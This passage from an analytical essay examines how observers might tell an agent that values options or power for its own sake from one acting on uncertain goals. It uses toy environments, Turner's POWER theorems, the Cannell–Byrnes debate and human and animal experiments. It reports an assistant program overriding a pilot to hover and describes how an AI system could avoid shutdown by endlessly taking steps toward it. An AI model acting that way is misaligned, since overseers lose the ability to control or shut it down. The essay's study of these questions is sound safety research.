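This theorem holds for most reward functions, but the agents people build or meet need not have typical ones. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that such theorems assume almost nothing about an AI system's designers, although the designers' choices largely determine its goals. He cites work by Dmitri Gallow, who found that with so few assumptions we can expect agents only to preserve their options, preserve their current goals, and leave less to chance. Preserving options is enough to explain why an agent enters hall H.

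Seeking POWER isn't always best for an agent that knows its goal. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where one action leads to a POWER of ¾ and another to ⅔, yet the first action is optimal for only a third of reward functions. A house with a balcony produces the same figures. From the entrance, the agent can go to the balcony or straight into a hall that leads to A and B. From the balcony, it can stay there or continue into the hall. Rewards are random, as before, and the agent barely discounts the future.

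An agent that knows its rewards goes to the balcony only if it likes the balcony better than both rooms, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise the balcony is a detour. An agent that will learn its rewards after the first step always goes to the balcony, because that keeps all three places available, even though it means arriving one step later. An observer who watched many agents in this house could therefore tell whether they knew their rewards when they set out.

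### Gambling on the number of exits

Choices between gambles whose prizes are menus might distinguish uncertain wants from an empowerment drive, even though choices between sure menus can't. Nehring (1999) extended Kreps's theorem to such gambles and showed that agents with uncertain wants prefer "more opportunities in expectation".

Suppose the agent can choose between a hall with three exits and a hall that has either one exit or seven, with equal probability. It learns the number of exits when it arrives. If it will want exactly one of N rooms, all equally likely, a hall with exits to n of them gives it an n/N chance of reaching that room. The hall with three exits is worth 3/N and the gamble is worth ½ × 1/N + ½ × 7/N = 4/N, so this agent gambles. An agent that maximises its expected empowerment chooses the hall with three exits, because that hall gives it log₂3 = 1.585 bits and the gamble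 gives it only ½ × 0 + ½ × log₂7 = 1.404 bits.

This does not always separate the two explanations, because the agent's choice depends on the kind of uncertainty it has about what it will want. If each room's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, as in the POWER calculation, the agent also takes the three sure exits. The table adds a gamble with fifteen exits instead of seven, and another kind of uncertainty, the Gumbel distribution, which is explained below.

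| What the agent will want | Three sure exits | One or seven | One or fifteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of N rooms | 3/N | 4/N | 8/N |
| Rewards between 0 and 1 | 0.750 | 0.688 | 0.719 |
| Gumbel rewards | 1.676 | 1.550 | 1.931 |
| Empowerment | 1.585 | 1.404 | 1.953 |

An agent that will want one room but does not yet know which takes both gambles. The agent with rewards between 0 and 1 refuses both, and would do so even if the better hall had a million exits, because its best room can never be worth more than 1. The empowerment agent refuses the chance of seven exits but accepts the chance of fifteen. A pair of gambles can therefore distinguish an empowerment agent from either kind of agent that is uncertain what it will want.

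Choices between gambles can also show that some drives for options cannot be explained by uncertain wants. Suppose an agent values a menu at the square of its size, so that one, two and three rooms are worth 1, 4 and 9. It ranks sure menus as an empowerment agent does, but it prefers an even chance of {A} or {A, B, C}, worth 5 on average, to an even chance of {A, B} or {A, C}, worth 4. No agent with uncertain wants can have this preference, because the second gamble is always at least as good for it. If its favourite turns out to be A, the gambles are equally good. If its favourite turns out to be B or C, each gamble offers the favourite half the time, and the second never leaves the agent with a worse fallback. An empowerment agent prefers the second gamble, which averages 1 bit against 0.79 bits for the first, so this test does not rule out uncertain wants as an explanation for its choices.

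### Wants that match empowerment exactly

Some uncertain wants lead to the same choices as empowerment in every gamble over the number of exits. Suppose that each room's reward is an independent draw from a Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use for extremes such as a river's highest level in a year. The probability that a single draw is at most x is

P(reward ≤ x) = exp(−e⁻ˣ)

The best of n rooms is at most x only if all n rewards are, so we raise this probability to the nth power:

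P(best of n ≤ x) = exp(−n e⁻ˣ) = exp(−e^−(x − ln n))

This is the original distribution moved up by ln n. A single draw averages about 0.577, so the expected value of the best of n rooms is about ln n + 0.577. Empowerment is log₂n, which is ln n divided by about 0.693. The two measures differ only in their unit and zero point, so an agent that maximises the average of one makes the same choices as an agent that maximises the average of the other. In the table, both agents refuse the chance of seven exits and accept the chance of fifteen.

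Gumbel rewards have no upper limit, and Turner and colleagues define POWER only for bounded rewards. When the number of rooms is finite, however, much simpler wants with bounded rewards also produce the match. With three rooms, it holds if the agent has a 58.5 per cent chance of wanting one particular room, with each room equally likely, and a 41.5 per cent chance of being content with either of two, with each pair equally likely. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it is satisfied and 0 otherwise.

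| Rooms on the menu | Chance of satisfaction | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.472 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.805 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.585 |

Each additional bit of empowerment raises the chance of satisfaction by one third, so the two agents rank all gambles over these menus the same way. For any finite number of rooms, there are wants that make the two rankings match.

An observer might still learn something from an agent that follows the logarithm closely through dozens of gambles. The empowerment explanation predicts this behaviour, whereas uncertain wants predict it only if the probabilities happen to be right. As in the calculation for repeated entries into hall H, the less likely the observer thought such probabilities beforehand, the more the evidence would favour empowerment, though it would never refute uncertain wants.

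### Exits that sometimes fail

Empowerment and uncertainty about future wants can favour different choices when exits are unreliable. Suppose an agent must choose between two halls, each with one door marked for room A and one for room B. In the steady hall, each door leads to the wrong room a quarter of the time. In the erratic hall, there is a 40 per cent chance that both doors work perfectly. Otherwise, either door is equally likely to lead to either room. A lamp in the erratic hall shows whether the doors are working before the agent picks one.

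For an agent with an ordinary goal, all that matters is the chance of reaching the room it wants. This is 0.75 in the steady hall. In the erratic hall it is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. If the room it wants is worth u and the other is worth v, the steady hall is better by

(0.75u + 0.25v) − (0.7u + 0.3v) = 0.05(u − v)

This is positive unless the agent is indifferent between the rooms. It stays positive when we average over any distribution of wants, as long as the agent knows what it wants when it picks a door. Any agent that maximises expected utility over the two rooms and isn't indifferent between them therefore prefers the steady hall, whether it learns its wants early or late. Even the agent with Gumbel rewards, whose choices among gambles exactly matched those of an empowerment agent, prefers the steady hall by about 0.07.

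An empowerment agent prefers the erratic hall. That hall gives it perfect control (1 bit) 40% of the time and no control (0 bits) the rest of the time, for an average of 0.4 bits. In the other hall, the two doors go wrong a quarter of the time, which gives the agent only 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits, where 0.811 is the entropy of a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time.

The difference arises because an ordinary goal's value is linear in reliability and empowerment is not. Doors that work 75 per cent of the time are halfway between pure chance and perfect control. They give an agent with an ordinary goal half the benefit of perfect control, but give an agent that values empowerment less than a fifth. With the same steady hall, the two kinds of agent would choose differently whenever the chance of perfect control was between 18.9 and 50 per cent.

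We can also see, without calculating any values, why the ordinary agent prefers the steady hall. In that hall, the agent could reproduce the erratic hall's odds by deliberately taking the wrong door one time in ten, which would get it to the room it wants with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. It does better by always taking the right door, which raises that probability to 0.75.

In this test, an agent without control must have an equal chance of reaching each room. If lack of control always led to A, an agent that wanted A would prefer the erratic hall, where it would get A every time. The agent also needs the lamp to see whether the doors are working. Without the lamp, the erratic hall amounts to one whose doors fail 30 per cent of the time, with 0.119 bits of empowerment, and both agents choose the steady one. The builder should also repeat the offer with the halls swapped, since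 an agent might prefer one hall for an unrelated feature, such as its wallpaper.

### Agents that escape the test

An agent without an empowerment drive may still go to the erratic hall if working out what it wants takes effort. Suppose the right room is worth 1 and the effort of deliberating subtracts 0.1. In the steady hall, the agent deliberates every time, so its expected payoff is 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65. In the erratic hall, it looks at the lamp and deliberates only if the doors are working, so its expected payoff is 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.66. It chooses the erratic hall whenever deliberating subtracts more than 1/12 but less than 1/2.

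Ergin and Sarver (2005), in *A Unique Costly Contemplation Representation*, study agents that do not yet know what they will want. One of the axioms characterising these agents is aversion to contingent planning, which means roughly that they would rather know which menu they face before working out what to choose from it. The experimenter can reduce this problem by making wants easy to discover, for example by putting the prize in one of the rooms and switching on a light over its door once the agent enters a hall.

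Some agents that violate expected utility may also enter the erratic hall because they are uncertain what they will want. Suppose an agent favours certainty, so that certainty of the right room is worth 1 to it, a 75 per cent chance only 0.6 and an even chance only 0.4. If it values each situation as it will look once the lamp has come on, and then averages, the erratic hall is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, more than the steady hall's 0.6. If it instead combines the stages into one overall chance, it prefers the steady hall, which offers 75 per cent rather than 70. Entering the erratic hall therefore rules out uncertain wants as the explanation only for agents that satisfy expected utility and can easily find out what they want.

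An agent that values options for their own sake may also choose the steady hall, if it measures options differently. Turner and colleagues consider POWER a better measure than empowerment for agents that act over time, because empowerment depends only on which states the agent can be in at the end of an arbitrary horizon. Suppose someone picks a drink and then a room. In one house the drink determines the room, and in another they can pick each freely. Both houses have two possible drinks and two possible rooms, so the starting state in each has one bit of empowerment, whether the horizon is one step or two. The second house has more POWER, because the person can always get both the drink and the room they like best. Turner and colleagues add that measuring empowerment over whole sequences of states could fix this problem.

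An agent could value POWER for its own sake, as an empowerment agent values empowerment, and recalculate it whenever the doors change. It would choose the steady hall, because POWER is linear in reliability. It would make the same choices as an agent that expected its wants to be drawn from the distribution used to calculate POWER, whatever the arrangement of doors, the gamble or the degree of reliability. An observer would therefore need evidence other than their choice of menu to tell the two agents apart.

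## What the agent does with the options it has kept

An agent that values POWER for its own sake always chooses the same hall as an agent with the matching uncertain wants, but the two behave differently once inside. The agent with uncertain wants finds out which room it wants and goes there. The other agent has no use for any particular room, and entering one would lower its POWER.

### Spending

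An agent spends its options when it gives up other reachable outcomes to obtain one. In the original house, every agent had to do this on its second step, so doing it was not evidence of what the agent valued. This changes if the builder lets the agent wait in a hall for as long as it likes. From hall H, it can be in any of four places one step later, the hall itself or one of the three rooms, so H has log₂4 = 2 bits of empowerment. The rooms still have none. If the agent receives the empowerment of its current state on every step and γ is 0.9, staying in H forever is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 and entering a room is worth nothing, so an empowerment agent never leaves the hall.

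An agent that gets a prize of 1 for entering room B goes in straight away, because waiting one step would reduce the prize's value to 0.9. An agent that doesn't yet know what it wants waits until it finds out, and then goes in.

The same test works on the agent with Gumbel rewards, whose choices between reliable halls exactly match those of an empowerment agent. With three such rooms, the best is worth 3 × ln(3/2) ≈ 1.22 more than the second best on average. Once the agent knows its rewards, it will accept a toll of up to that amount, on average, to enter its favourite room instead of the next best. An empowerment agent won't accept any toll to enter one room rather than another, since all of them leave it with zero bits.

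Some agents have both motives. Suppose room B gives a reward of b for every step the agent spends there, and each bit of empowerment is worth w per step. The agent leaves H for B if b is greater than 2w. An agent that leaves may therefore still have an empowerment drive, but one weaker than its desire for B. The observer can estimate how strong the drive is by varying b.

### The dispute over cashing in

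Cannell proposed that a powerful AI system should maximise humanity's empowerment, because power helps people to get whatever they want. Byrnes (2022), in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, objects that people want power largely for the sake of other things, such as beauty, friendship and fun. A system that valued only people's empowerment would not want them to "cash in" their power for those things, or even to want to do so.

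The system would stop people from using the power it wants them to have, which seems contradictory. Byrnes answers that the system wants people to be empowered later, and power they use now is power they won't have later. The same reasoning applies at every later date, so the system would never let them use it.

The argument also applies to an agent that keeps its own options open. For example, in *Assistance via Empowerment* (2020), researchers trained a program to help a pilot land a spacecraft in a computer game. They rewarded it for both the game's usual score and the pilot's empowerment. Stephen Zhao points out that when they gave empowerment too much weight, the program tended to override the pilot and hover. Landing would have reduced the number of places the craft could go next.

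Cannell replies that hovering is empowering only over a short horizon. If fuel were limited, a crash meant death, and the pilot could live on the surface for years, an agent with a longer horizon would land. As in the house with the ballroom, the observer has to know how far ahead the agent looks.

He also argues that much of what looks like spending converts one kind of option into another. Someone who spends money on an evening with friends gains social influence, and a tourist who takes a submarine trip gains knowledge and a good story. His example of real spending is an expensive meal eaten alone at home. A fair test should therefore offer the agent something that leaves it with no new options, as the rooms in the house do.

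Cannell's main reply to Byrnes is that "long term utility never wants us to 'cash' in empowerment". On this view, people who care about the distant future would also keep investing, so a system that stopped them from spending would be doing what their long-term goals require. For short-term wants, he suggests the system learn what people want and how heavily they discount the future.

### How long a goal-directed agent waits

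Whether Cannell is right depends on how fast the agent's resources grow and how heavily it discounts later rewards. Suppose an agent's resources grow by a fraction g on each step, and it can spend them all at once for a reward equal to the amount spent. Waiting one step multiplies the discounted reward by γ(1 + g), where γ is the discount factor, so the agent should wait if this product is greater than 1 and spend at once if it is less. With γ = 0.99, it should wait if its resources grow by more than about 1% per step.

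| Conditions | Effect of waiting one step | Goal-directed agent | Agent that values only options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 2 per cent | × 1.0098 | waits | waits |
| Growth of 2 per cent, with a 2 per cent risk of theft | × 0.9896 | spends at once | waits |
| Growth of 0.5 per cent | × 0.9950 | spends at once | waits |

The goal-directed agent is indifferent between spending its resources now and keeping them when they grow by about 1.01 per cent. If γ were 0.999, this threshold would fall to about 0.1 per cent, which supports Cannell's point that more patient agents behave more like agents that seek empowerment. But if resources don't grow, even a very patient agent that knows what it wants spends them at once.

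Cannell is right that, with growth of 2 per cent and no deadline, waiting one more step is always better than spending now. Spending after 100 steps is worth 2.65 times as much as spending immediately, and spending after 200 steps 7 times as much. There is therefore no best time to spend, but an agent that always waits one more step gets no reward at all and ends up in the situation Byrnes describes. Cannell's calculation gives a goal-directed agent a reason not to spend yet, but the resources are valuable to it only because it could eventually spend them.

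An observer who watches for 50 steps with growth at 2 per cent sees both agents hoard in the same way. If the observer slows growth to 0.5 per cent or introduces a risk of theft, the agents immediately behave differently. A deadline also helps, because a goal-directed agent will buy something by step 100 if the only shop closes after that. An agent that values only options may buy something too, since its money will be useless afterwards. The observer can prevent this by making the last purchase slightly unpleasant, for example with a long queue that only an agent that wants the goods has a reason to join.

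The observer also needs to know something about the goal. An agent that wants a single item costing 50 per cent more than it has will save for 82 steps even when growth is 0.5 per cent per step. But if the reward is the square root of the amount spent, an agent that must spend everything in a single purchase will do so immediately even when growth is 2 per cent, because 0.99 × √1.02 is slightly less than 1.

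An agent that values options for their own sake may also have a deadline. Cannell suggests that an AI system could aim to maximise people's empowerment in 2048 and not care how they used it in 2049. An agent that valued only its own empowerment in 2048 would have no reason to protect its options in 2049, so an observer who began watching that year might wrongly conclude that it had kept them for some other goal.

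### When a small reward for the means is enough

An agent may also hoard because it has a fixed reward for one particular means. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how small that reward can be. Their example has three states and two actions, move and stay:

- In the common state, the reward is 0. If the agent chooses to move, it has a small probability ε of reaching the instrumental goal.
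- At the instrumental goal, the reward is −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the terminal goal.
- At the terminal goal, the reward is a large number M. The agent then returns to the common state.

Marklund and colleagues judge the agent by its average reward per step, without discounting. The agent does best by always moving. It does worst by going to the instrumental goal and staying there, which gives an average of −1.

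For example, let ε be 0.01 and M be 100. A round trip takes 102 steps on average, nearly all of them in the common state, and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer mistakenly gives the agent a reward of M/20 = 5 at the instrumental goal. By this faulty measure, staying there earns 5 per step, while the round trip earns 105/102 ≈ 1.03 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever, earning −1 per step by the designer's true measure.

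Marklund and colleagues define the general mistake as mixing reward with value. The value V of a state measures how much reward the agent can expect from that state onwards, relative to the best average. A faulty reward function conflates reward and value to degree β if, apart from its unit and zero point, it equals

(1 − β) × true reward + β × V

In the numerical example, with V set to zero at the common state, V is about 97 at the instrumental goal and 99 at the terminal goal. The instrumental goal has a high value because the large prize is only one step away. If the agent's reward is a mixture of 97 per cent reward and 3 per cent value, it earns 1.94 per step at the instrumental goal and 1.00 per step on the round trip, so it stays at the instrumental goal. The agent switches from making the round trip to staying when β, the weight on value, passes about 2 per cent.

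Marklund and colleagues' first theorem states that the same thing happens for any minimum degree of conflation, however small, if M is large enough and ε small enough. This is possible because, in this environment, the agent can't visit the high-reward state often and can remain in a state with high value but low reward. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and they leave a more general version to later work.

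An agent that never moves on from a means may still care mainly about its true goal, which supplied 97 per cent of the reward function in the example. An empowerment agent, which values options for their own sake, would also stay at the instrumental goal, so staying doesn't show which kind of agent it is. The instrumental goal has one bit of empowerment, because the agent can choose between staying and moving on, while the common state has only about 0.005 bits, because moving rarely has any effect there. Closing the way to the terminal goal before the next run would distinguish the two agents. The agent with the faulty reward would still go to the instrumental goal, but the empowerment agent would avoid it because it would now be a dead end.

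### When the observer mistakes value for reward

An observer can also wrongly conclude that an agent values a means for its own sake. In an example by Marklund and colleagues, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them but want to be healthy. To help her, an assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

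The standard way to learn a person's rewards is to have them choose between short sequences of events, on the assumption that they are more likely to choose the sequence with the higher total reward. But people also consider what is likely to happen after a sequence ends, so Marklund and colleagues model the person as adding the value V of each sequence's final state to its total reward.

Suppose each question compares two single steps from the same starting state. Both totals include the reward for that state, so it cancels out, and the person's choices depend only on the difference in V between the two states that follow. The learning method attributes this difference to reward. By Marklund and colleagues' second theorem, the method returns V itself plus a constant if it has unlimited data and enough questions to link all the states.

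In the house, someone who wants room B will say they would rather enter hall H than hall K. This kind of method would record a reward for being in H, as if the person liked the hall for its own sake.

A third theorem applies this result to the three-state example. An agent that maximises the rewards the method has learned stays at the instrumental goal forever whenever M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). With ε = 0.01, this threshold is about 1.01, so the terminal goal doesn't need a large reward for this to happen. If the questions compare longer sequences, the method returns a mixture of reward and value, and Marklund and colleagues say that severe misalignment still follows.

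Something similar happened in 2018, when Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely, because the learned reward function rewarded it for being there.

Marklund and colleagues also use the idea to explain how an AI system might avoid being shut down without instrumental convergence, the usual explanation. If people want the system to shut down and it learns to value the steps towards shutdown, it may keep taking those steps without ever finishing, because shutting down would end the reward. An observer would see the system stay on, even though neither a drive for options nor any further goal kept it running.

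### Options nobody wants to use

Another test offers the agent options it has no reason to use. A commenter on Byrnes's post imagined a button that would give them a hundred new ways to be tortured, any of which they could activate at will. They would not press it, but would be strongly tempted by a button that gave them a hundred new pleasures on the same terms.

An empowerment agent would treat the two buttons alike. If it could already reach three outcomes, either button would raise the number to 103 and its empowerment from 1.585 bits to 6.69. A goal-directed agent would value the pleasures because one of them might be better than anything it can already reach, but it would place no value on the tortures, since it could always ignore them.

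A perfectly rational agent that could ignore the tortures would be indifferent to pressing the button, but the commenter refuses to press it. That refusal violates Kreps's axiom that a menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains. One good reason to refuse is the risk of choosing a torture by mistake. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 values each of the three original outcomes at 1 and each torture at −10. With the tortures available, it would choose one of them about once in 1,800 visits, so it would accept a small loss to avoid pressing the button.

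Charging a small fee to press the button separates the two explanations more clearly. An empowerment agent will pay the fee to gain the extra 5.1 bits, but an agent that is certain it will never want any of the tortures will not.

Someone defending the goal-directed explanation can reply that the agent might want any of these options one day. For example, a person might come to want suffering as a penance. If the prize for satisfying such a want is 1, an agent that pays 0.05 for the button must think it has at least a 5 per cent chance of wanting one of the new options. The observer can check this by letting the agent buy the button many times and recording how often it uses one of those options. If the chance is really 5 per cent, the probability that the agent never uses one in 200 independent trials is about 1 in 28,500.

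However, the agent may be keeping its options as protection against something rare and serious, as people keep fire extinguishers. An agent might give up 0.05 to keep an option that it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of needing and that would then be worth 500. It would be normal for that option to go unused for 200 trials. To rule this out, the observer has to limit how valuable the unused options could be.

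Most of this difficulty goes away if the new options are all worse than one the agent already has. Suppose a cash machine has one button, which dispenses £100, and the builder adds 99 more, one for each whole number of pounds from £1 to £99. The machine's empowerment rises from zero to log₂100 = 6.64 bits, but someone who always prefers more money to less will never use the new buttons. To explain why an agent pays for them, the defender would have to suppose that the agent might one day want less than £100.

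The commenter concluded that people value the ability to reach states they desire, not the ability to reach as many states as possible. An agent could likewise value the number of pleasant outcomes within its reach without caring whether it ever obtains one. It would refuse the torture button and press the pleasure button, as a goal-directed agent would. The spending test could still identify it, because it would stay in a hall with three pleasant rooms and never enter one.

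### Taking the value out of the outcomes

Psychologists use a method called outcome devaluation to test whether an animal acts in order to obtain a particular outcome. They make the outcome unattractive, without changing how the animal can get it, and then see whether the animal still tries to get it.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet. The rats also received another kind whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then removed the lever and used injections of lithium chloride, which causes nausea, to give some rats an aversion to the pellets they had worked for and others an aversion to the free ones. Finally, they gave all the rats access to the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced food.

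The rats averse to the pellets they had worked for pressed the lever less than those averse to the free pellets. This suggests that the rats combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing produced a certain pellet and that this pellet was now unpleasant. The illness itself doesn't explain the difference, because both groups had experienced nausea. The rats also couldn't have learned during the test that pressing led to a food they disliked, because no food came.

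An experimenter can apply the same method to options by devaluing every outcome they lead to. In the original house, where the agent can't wait, the agent first learns which rooms each hall opens onto. The experimenter then takes the agent out of the house and makes the contents of all three rooms unattractive to it, leaving the doors where they are. When the agent returns to the entrance, it faces a small penalty for entering H and none for entering K. An agent that entered H to get to the rooms no longer has a reason to accept the penalty. An empowerment agent will still accept it, because H has the same three exits.

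Devaluation changes what the agent wants but not its empowerment. Bricking up doors can change the agent's empowerment while its goal stays the same. If H opens only onto B, and K still opens only onto A, both halls have zero empowerment, but an agent that wants B still needs H. The next table shows whether each agent pays the toll.

| Change to the house | Agent that wants B | Empowerment agent | Agent that likes hall H |
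|---|---|---|---|
| None | pays | pays | pays |
| All three rooms lose their value | refuses | pays | pays |
| H opens only onto B | pays | refuses | pays |

Using both changes therefore separates an empowerment drive from a liking for the hall, which devaluation alone can't do. Devaluation also separates an agent that values POWER for its own sake from one with matching uncertainty about what it will want. The first agent calculates POWER from a fixed distribution of possible rewards, so it still prefers H after devaluation. The second no longer has a reason to give anything up for H if it stops expecting to want any of the rooms.

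The loss of value has to be permanent, and the agent has to know that it is. Someone who has just eaten a large dinner may not want any of the food in a supermarket, but will still buy some for tomorrow. Similarly, an agent that expects to want the rooms again has a goal-based reason to give something up to go through hall H. The devaluation also has to cover everything the agent might like about the rooms. If it enjoys the view from room C, for example, spoiling the food there won't remove its reason to go through H.

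Habit can also make a goal-directed agent fail the test. An agent can choose by working out where each hall leads and how much it now wants what is there, or it can save effort by storing a number for each hall, based on past rewards. The stored number doesn't change when the rooms lose their value while the agent is elsewhere. Suppose the stored value of H is 0.9, the toll is 0.1, and each visit to a worthless room reduces the stored value by 10%. The agent will pay the toll on its first 21 visits and refuse on the 22nd. If the experimenter ends every run in the hall, before the agent reaches a room, the hall's stored value may never change.

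Rats can behave this way too. In *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams (1982) found that rats that had earned 100 pellets before the pellets were devalued pressed the lever less afterwards, whereas rats that had earned 500 did not. An observer can reduce the problem by testing the agent early in its training, or by letting it enter the devalued rooms many times. A habit based on the rooms' former value will then fade, but an empowerment agent will keep giving something up to keep the rooms available.

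An empowerment drive can also become a habit. Suppose the agent stored a value for hall H when the hall had three exits. After the builder bricks up two of them, it will act like the agent with the frozen table until enough visits have lowered the stored value.

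## Attempts to tell the two apart in people, animals and language models

The rats in the devaluation experiments pressed a lever for a particular food, so those experiments did not test whether animals value options for their own sake. Salge and colleagues address that question with their behavioural empowerment hypothesis, which holds that evolution has produced organisms that act as if they were maximising their empowerment whenever they have no specific goal.

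Salge and colleagues start from the point that natural selection gives an individual animal little guidance. An animal burned by a fire moves away because it feels pain, not because it has worked out how the burn will affect its chances of survival. Pain serves as a proxy for the harm. They suggest that a preference for highly empowered states could similarly serve as a proxy for future reproductive success, useful in situations that selection never specifically prepared the animal for.

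Salge and colleagues propose only that organisms behave as if driven by empowerment, or use some suitable approximation of it. They don't defend the stronger hypothesis that living things actually compute their empowerment. An animal that doesn't yet know what it will want can make the same choices as an animal with an empowerment drive, so both can fit the weaker hypothesis. Confirming that hypothesis would therefore not show which motive an animal has.

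The hypothesis is also hard to test because it applies only when an agent has no specific goal. If a cat leaves a hall with three exits to lie in a cupboard with one, a defender can say that the cat wanted somewhere warm. To prevent this, an experimenter would have to decide beforehand what counts as having no specific goal, perhaps being fed, warm and rested, and then predict where the cat will go. But even a contented cat will be hungry tomorrow, so it may keep its options open for goals it doesn't have yet.

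Salge and colleagues accept that the hypothesis in its general form may be unsuitable for experiments, and propose applying it to one situation at a time. They would expect the states that people say they prefer to have high empowerment if those preferences rest on something like empowerment. The largest study of this kind used a computer game.

### Exploration in a video game

In Little Alchemy 2, players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine two elements at a time. A successful combination permanently adds a new element to the inventory. Fire and earth make lava, for example, and lava and sea make primordial soup. The game has 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work, or about one in 75. In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) analysed 4,691,033 combinations tried by 29,493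 unpaid online players, who on average tried 158 combinations and discovered 51 elements.

Brändle and colleagues define an element's empowerment as the number of different elements it can help make. "Human" leads to 83 and "alien" to only one, a UFO. This count is not a channel capacity, though its logarithm would rank the elements in the same order.

Players can't see the full list of successful combinations, so the researchers estimated what a sensible player would expect. They trained two neural networks on parts of the list, using word representations learned from Wikipedia. One predicted whether a combination would work, and the other predicted what it would make. If a combination had a 50 per cent chance of working and was certain to make a human if it did, its expected empowerment would be 0.5 × 83 = 41.5.

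The researchers then paired each combination a player tried with a random one the player could have tried instead, and tested which models predicted the real choice. The best model combined empowerment (coefficient 0.38) with a preference for rarely used elements (coefficient 0.22). In this kind of regression, a coefficient of 0.38 means that one more unit of the predictor multiplies the odds of a choice by about 1.46.

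| Rival explanation | What the player would prefer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | nothing in particular | Players used new elements at once more often if they were empowering (slope 0.47, against 0.04 for random play) |
| Uncertainty | elements used rarely so far | Empowerment had the larger coefficient, 0.38 against 0.22 |
| Recency | elements used recently | Empowerment still had a coefficient of 0.40 |
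| Success only | combinations likely to work | Empowerment still had a coefficient of 0.12 |
| A goal not yet settled | elements useful for many possible goals | Not tested |

Success was the hardest alternative explanation to separate from empowerment, because a combination that fails can't lead to anything. In one analysis, the researchers paired each successful choice with a random combination that would also have succeeded, and each failure with another failure. Empowerment, now calculated from the game's true list of combinations, still predicted players' choices (with a coefficient of 0.08), so players cared about more than whether the next combination would work.

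The success-only model, however, describes a player who looks only one step ahead. Clay and life make a human, and space and life make an alien, so each combination adds one element to the inventory and this player is indifferent between them. A player who wants to discover as many elements as possible and plans further ahead makes the human first, because it can lead to 83 more elements. This player has an ordinary goal but will often make the same choices as an empowerment-driven player.

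A player who hasn't settled on a goal also has a reason to make the human. If every element is equally likely to become the target, the human can help directly with up to 83 of the 720, and the alien with one. Brändle and colleagues mention something close to this, goal-conditioned exploration, but leave the comparison to future work. They note that someone who wants to make a solar cell will explore differently from someone who wants chicken soup. Their records contain each player's full sequence of combinations, so researchers could look for runs of choices that lead towards one target and away from more empowering elements.

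Players' decisions to stop are similarly ambiguous. They were more likely to continue after creating empowering elements (a coefficient of 0.41) and less likely to continue after successes as such (−0.31). A drive for empowerment would explain this, but a collector also has more reason to stay when many easy discoveries remain.

Nine of the 29,493 players found all 720 elements. They are not typical, but the last element each of them made could not have led to anything new, so a desire for further discoveries can't explain the effort they spent on it. They must also have wanted something else, such as a complete collection.

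Brändle and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment with two smaller games that had the same underlying structure. In Tiny Alchemy, 97 participants combined recognisable elements and tried 466 combinations on average. In Tiny Pixels, the elements had scrambled pictures and meaningless names, and 98 participants tried 159 combinations on average. Empowerment had a coefficient of 0.30 in Tiny Alchemy but −0.05 in Tiny Pixels, where the preference for rarely used elements was the only positive influence.

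This result shows that players used their knowledge of the world to guess where combinations would lead. Both explanations predict it, because a player who can't tell a human from an alien can't seek out the more empowering one, whatever their reason for wanting it.

Participants in both smaller games earned money for new elements, so they had a financial reason to make elements that would lead to more. Brändle and colleagues observe that unpaid players of the original game behaved similarly. This suggests that the unpaid players were highly motivated, but it also means that their choices resembled those of people with a known external goal.

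### What people give up in order to choose

The game lets choices and results vary together. Other experimenters have kept the rewards equal and varied only whether the participant chooses.

In *The Inherent Reward of Choice*, Leotti and Delgado (2011) showed participants cues that signalled whether they would make a choice or a computer would choose for them. Participants reported liking the choice cues more. Anticipating a choice increased activity in corticostriatal regions of the brain, including the ventral striatum, which also responds to rewards such as food and money.

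If choosing brings no more money on average than accepting the computer's choice, someone who cares only about money and knows this should like both cues equally. The design therefore removes the usual instrumental reason to prefer a choice, but it can't undo what participants learned beforehand. Choosing for oneself often leads to better results in ordinary life, so people may have come to like the prospect of choice for the same reason that an agent may store a high value for hall H.

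It is also unclear what sort of empowerment the choice provides. Someone who can pick either of two objects has one bit of empowerment over which object gets picked, but none over the money if both objects are equally likely to pay out. A participant who likes having the choice may therefore value control over the objects, or may mistakenly believe that choosing cleverly will win more often.

In *The Neurobiology of Personal Control During Reward Learning*, brain scans showed that cues for a choice produced more activity than cues for no choice in the putamen (part of the striatum), the cerebellum and the supplementary motor area. These regions help to control movement, so some of the activity may reflect preparation for choosing. Even a response in a reward region wouldn't show whether the person valued the choice as an end or as a promising means to some other goal.

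*Born to Choose* (Leotti, Iyengar and Ochsner, 2010) reviews evidence that people need to feel in control, and suggests that this need is probably both psychological and biological. A biological need for control could well be a motive in its own right. But people also need control to get nearly everything else they want, so its importance to well-being is compatible with valuing control either for its own sake or for other goals.

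A stronger test is whether people will accept a lower chance of reward in order to choose. In the second experiment of *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes*, 36 people first selected either a free option or a forced one. The free option let them choose between a target that paid out 75 per cent of the time and one that paid out 25 per cent. The forced option gave them a single target, which paid out 75 per cent of the time in the first block of trials, 85 per cent in the second and 95 per cent in the third.

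A participant who always picked the better target lost nothing by choosing freely in the first block, but gave up a 10 per cent chance of the reward in the second and a 20 per cent chance in the third. Someone who kept choosing freely in the second block but stopped in the third would therefore seem to value having a choice at between a tenth and a fifth of the reward.

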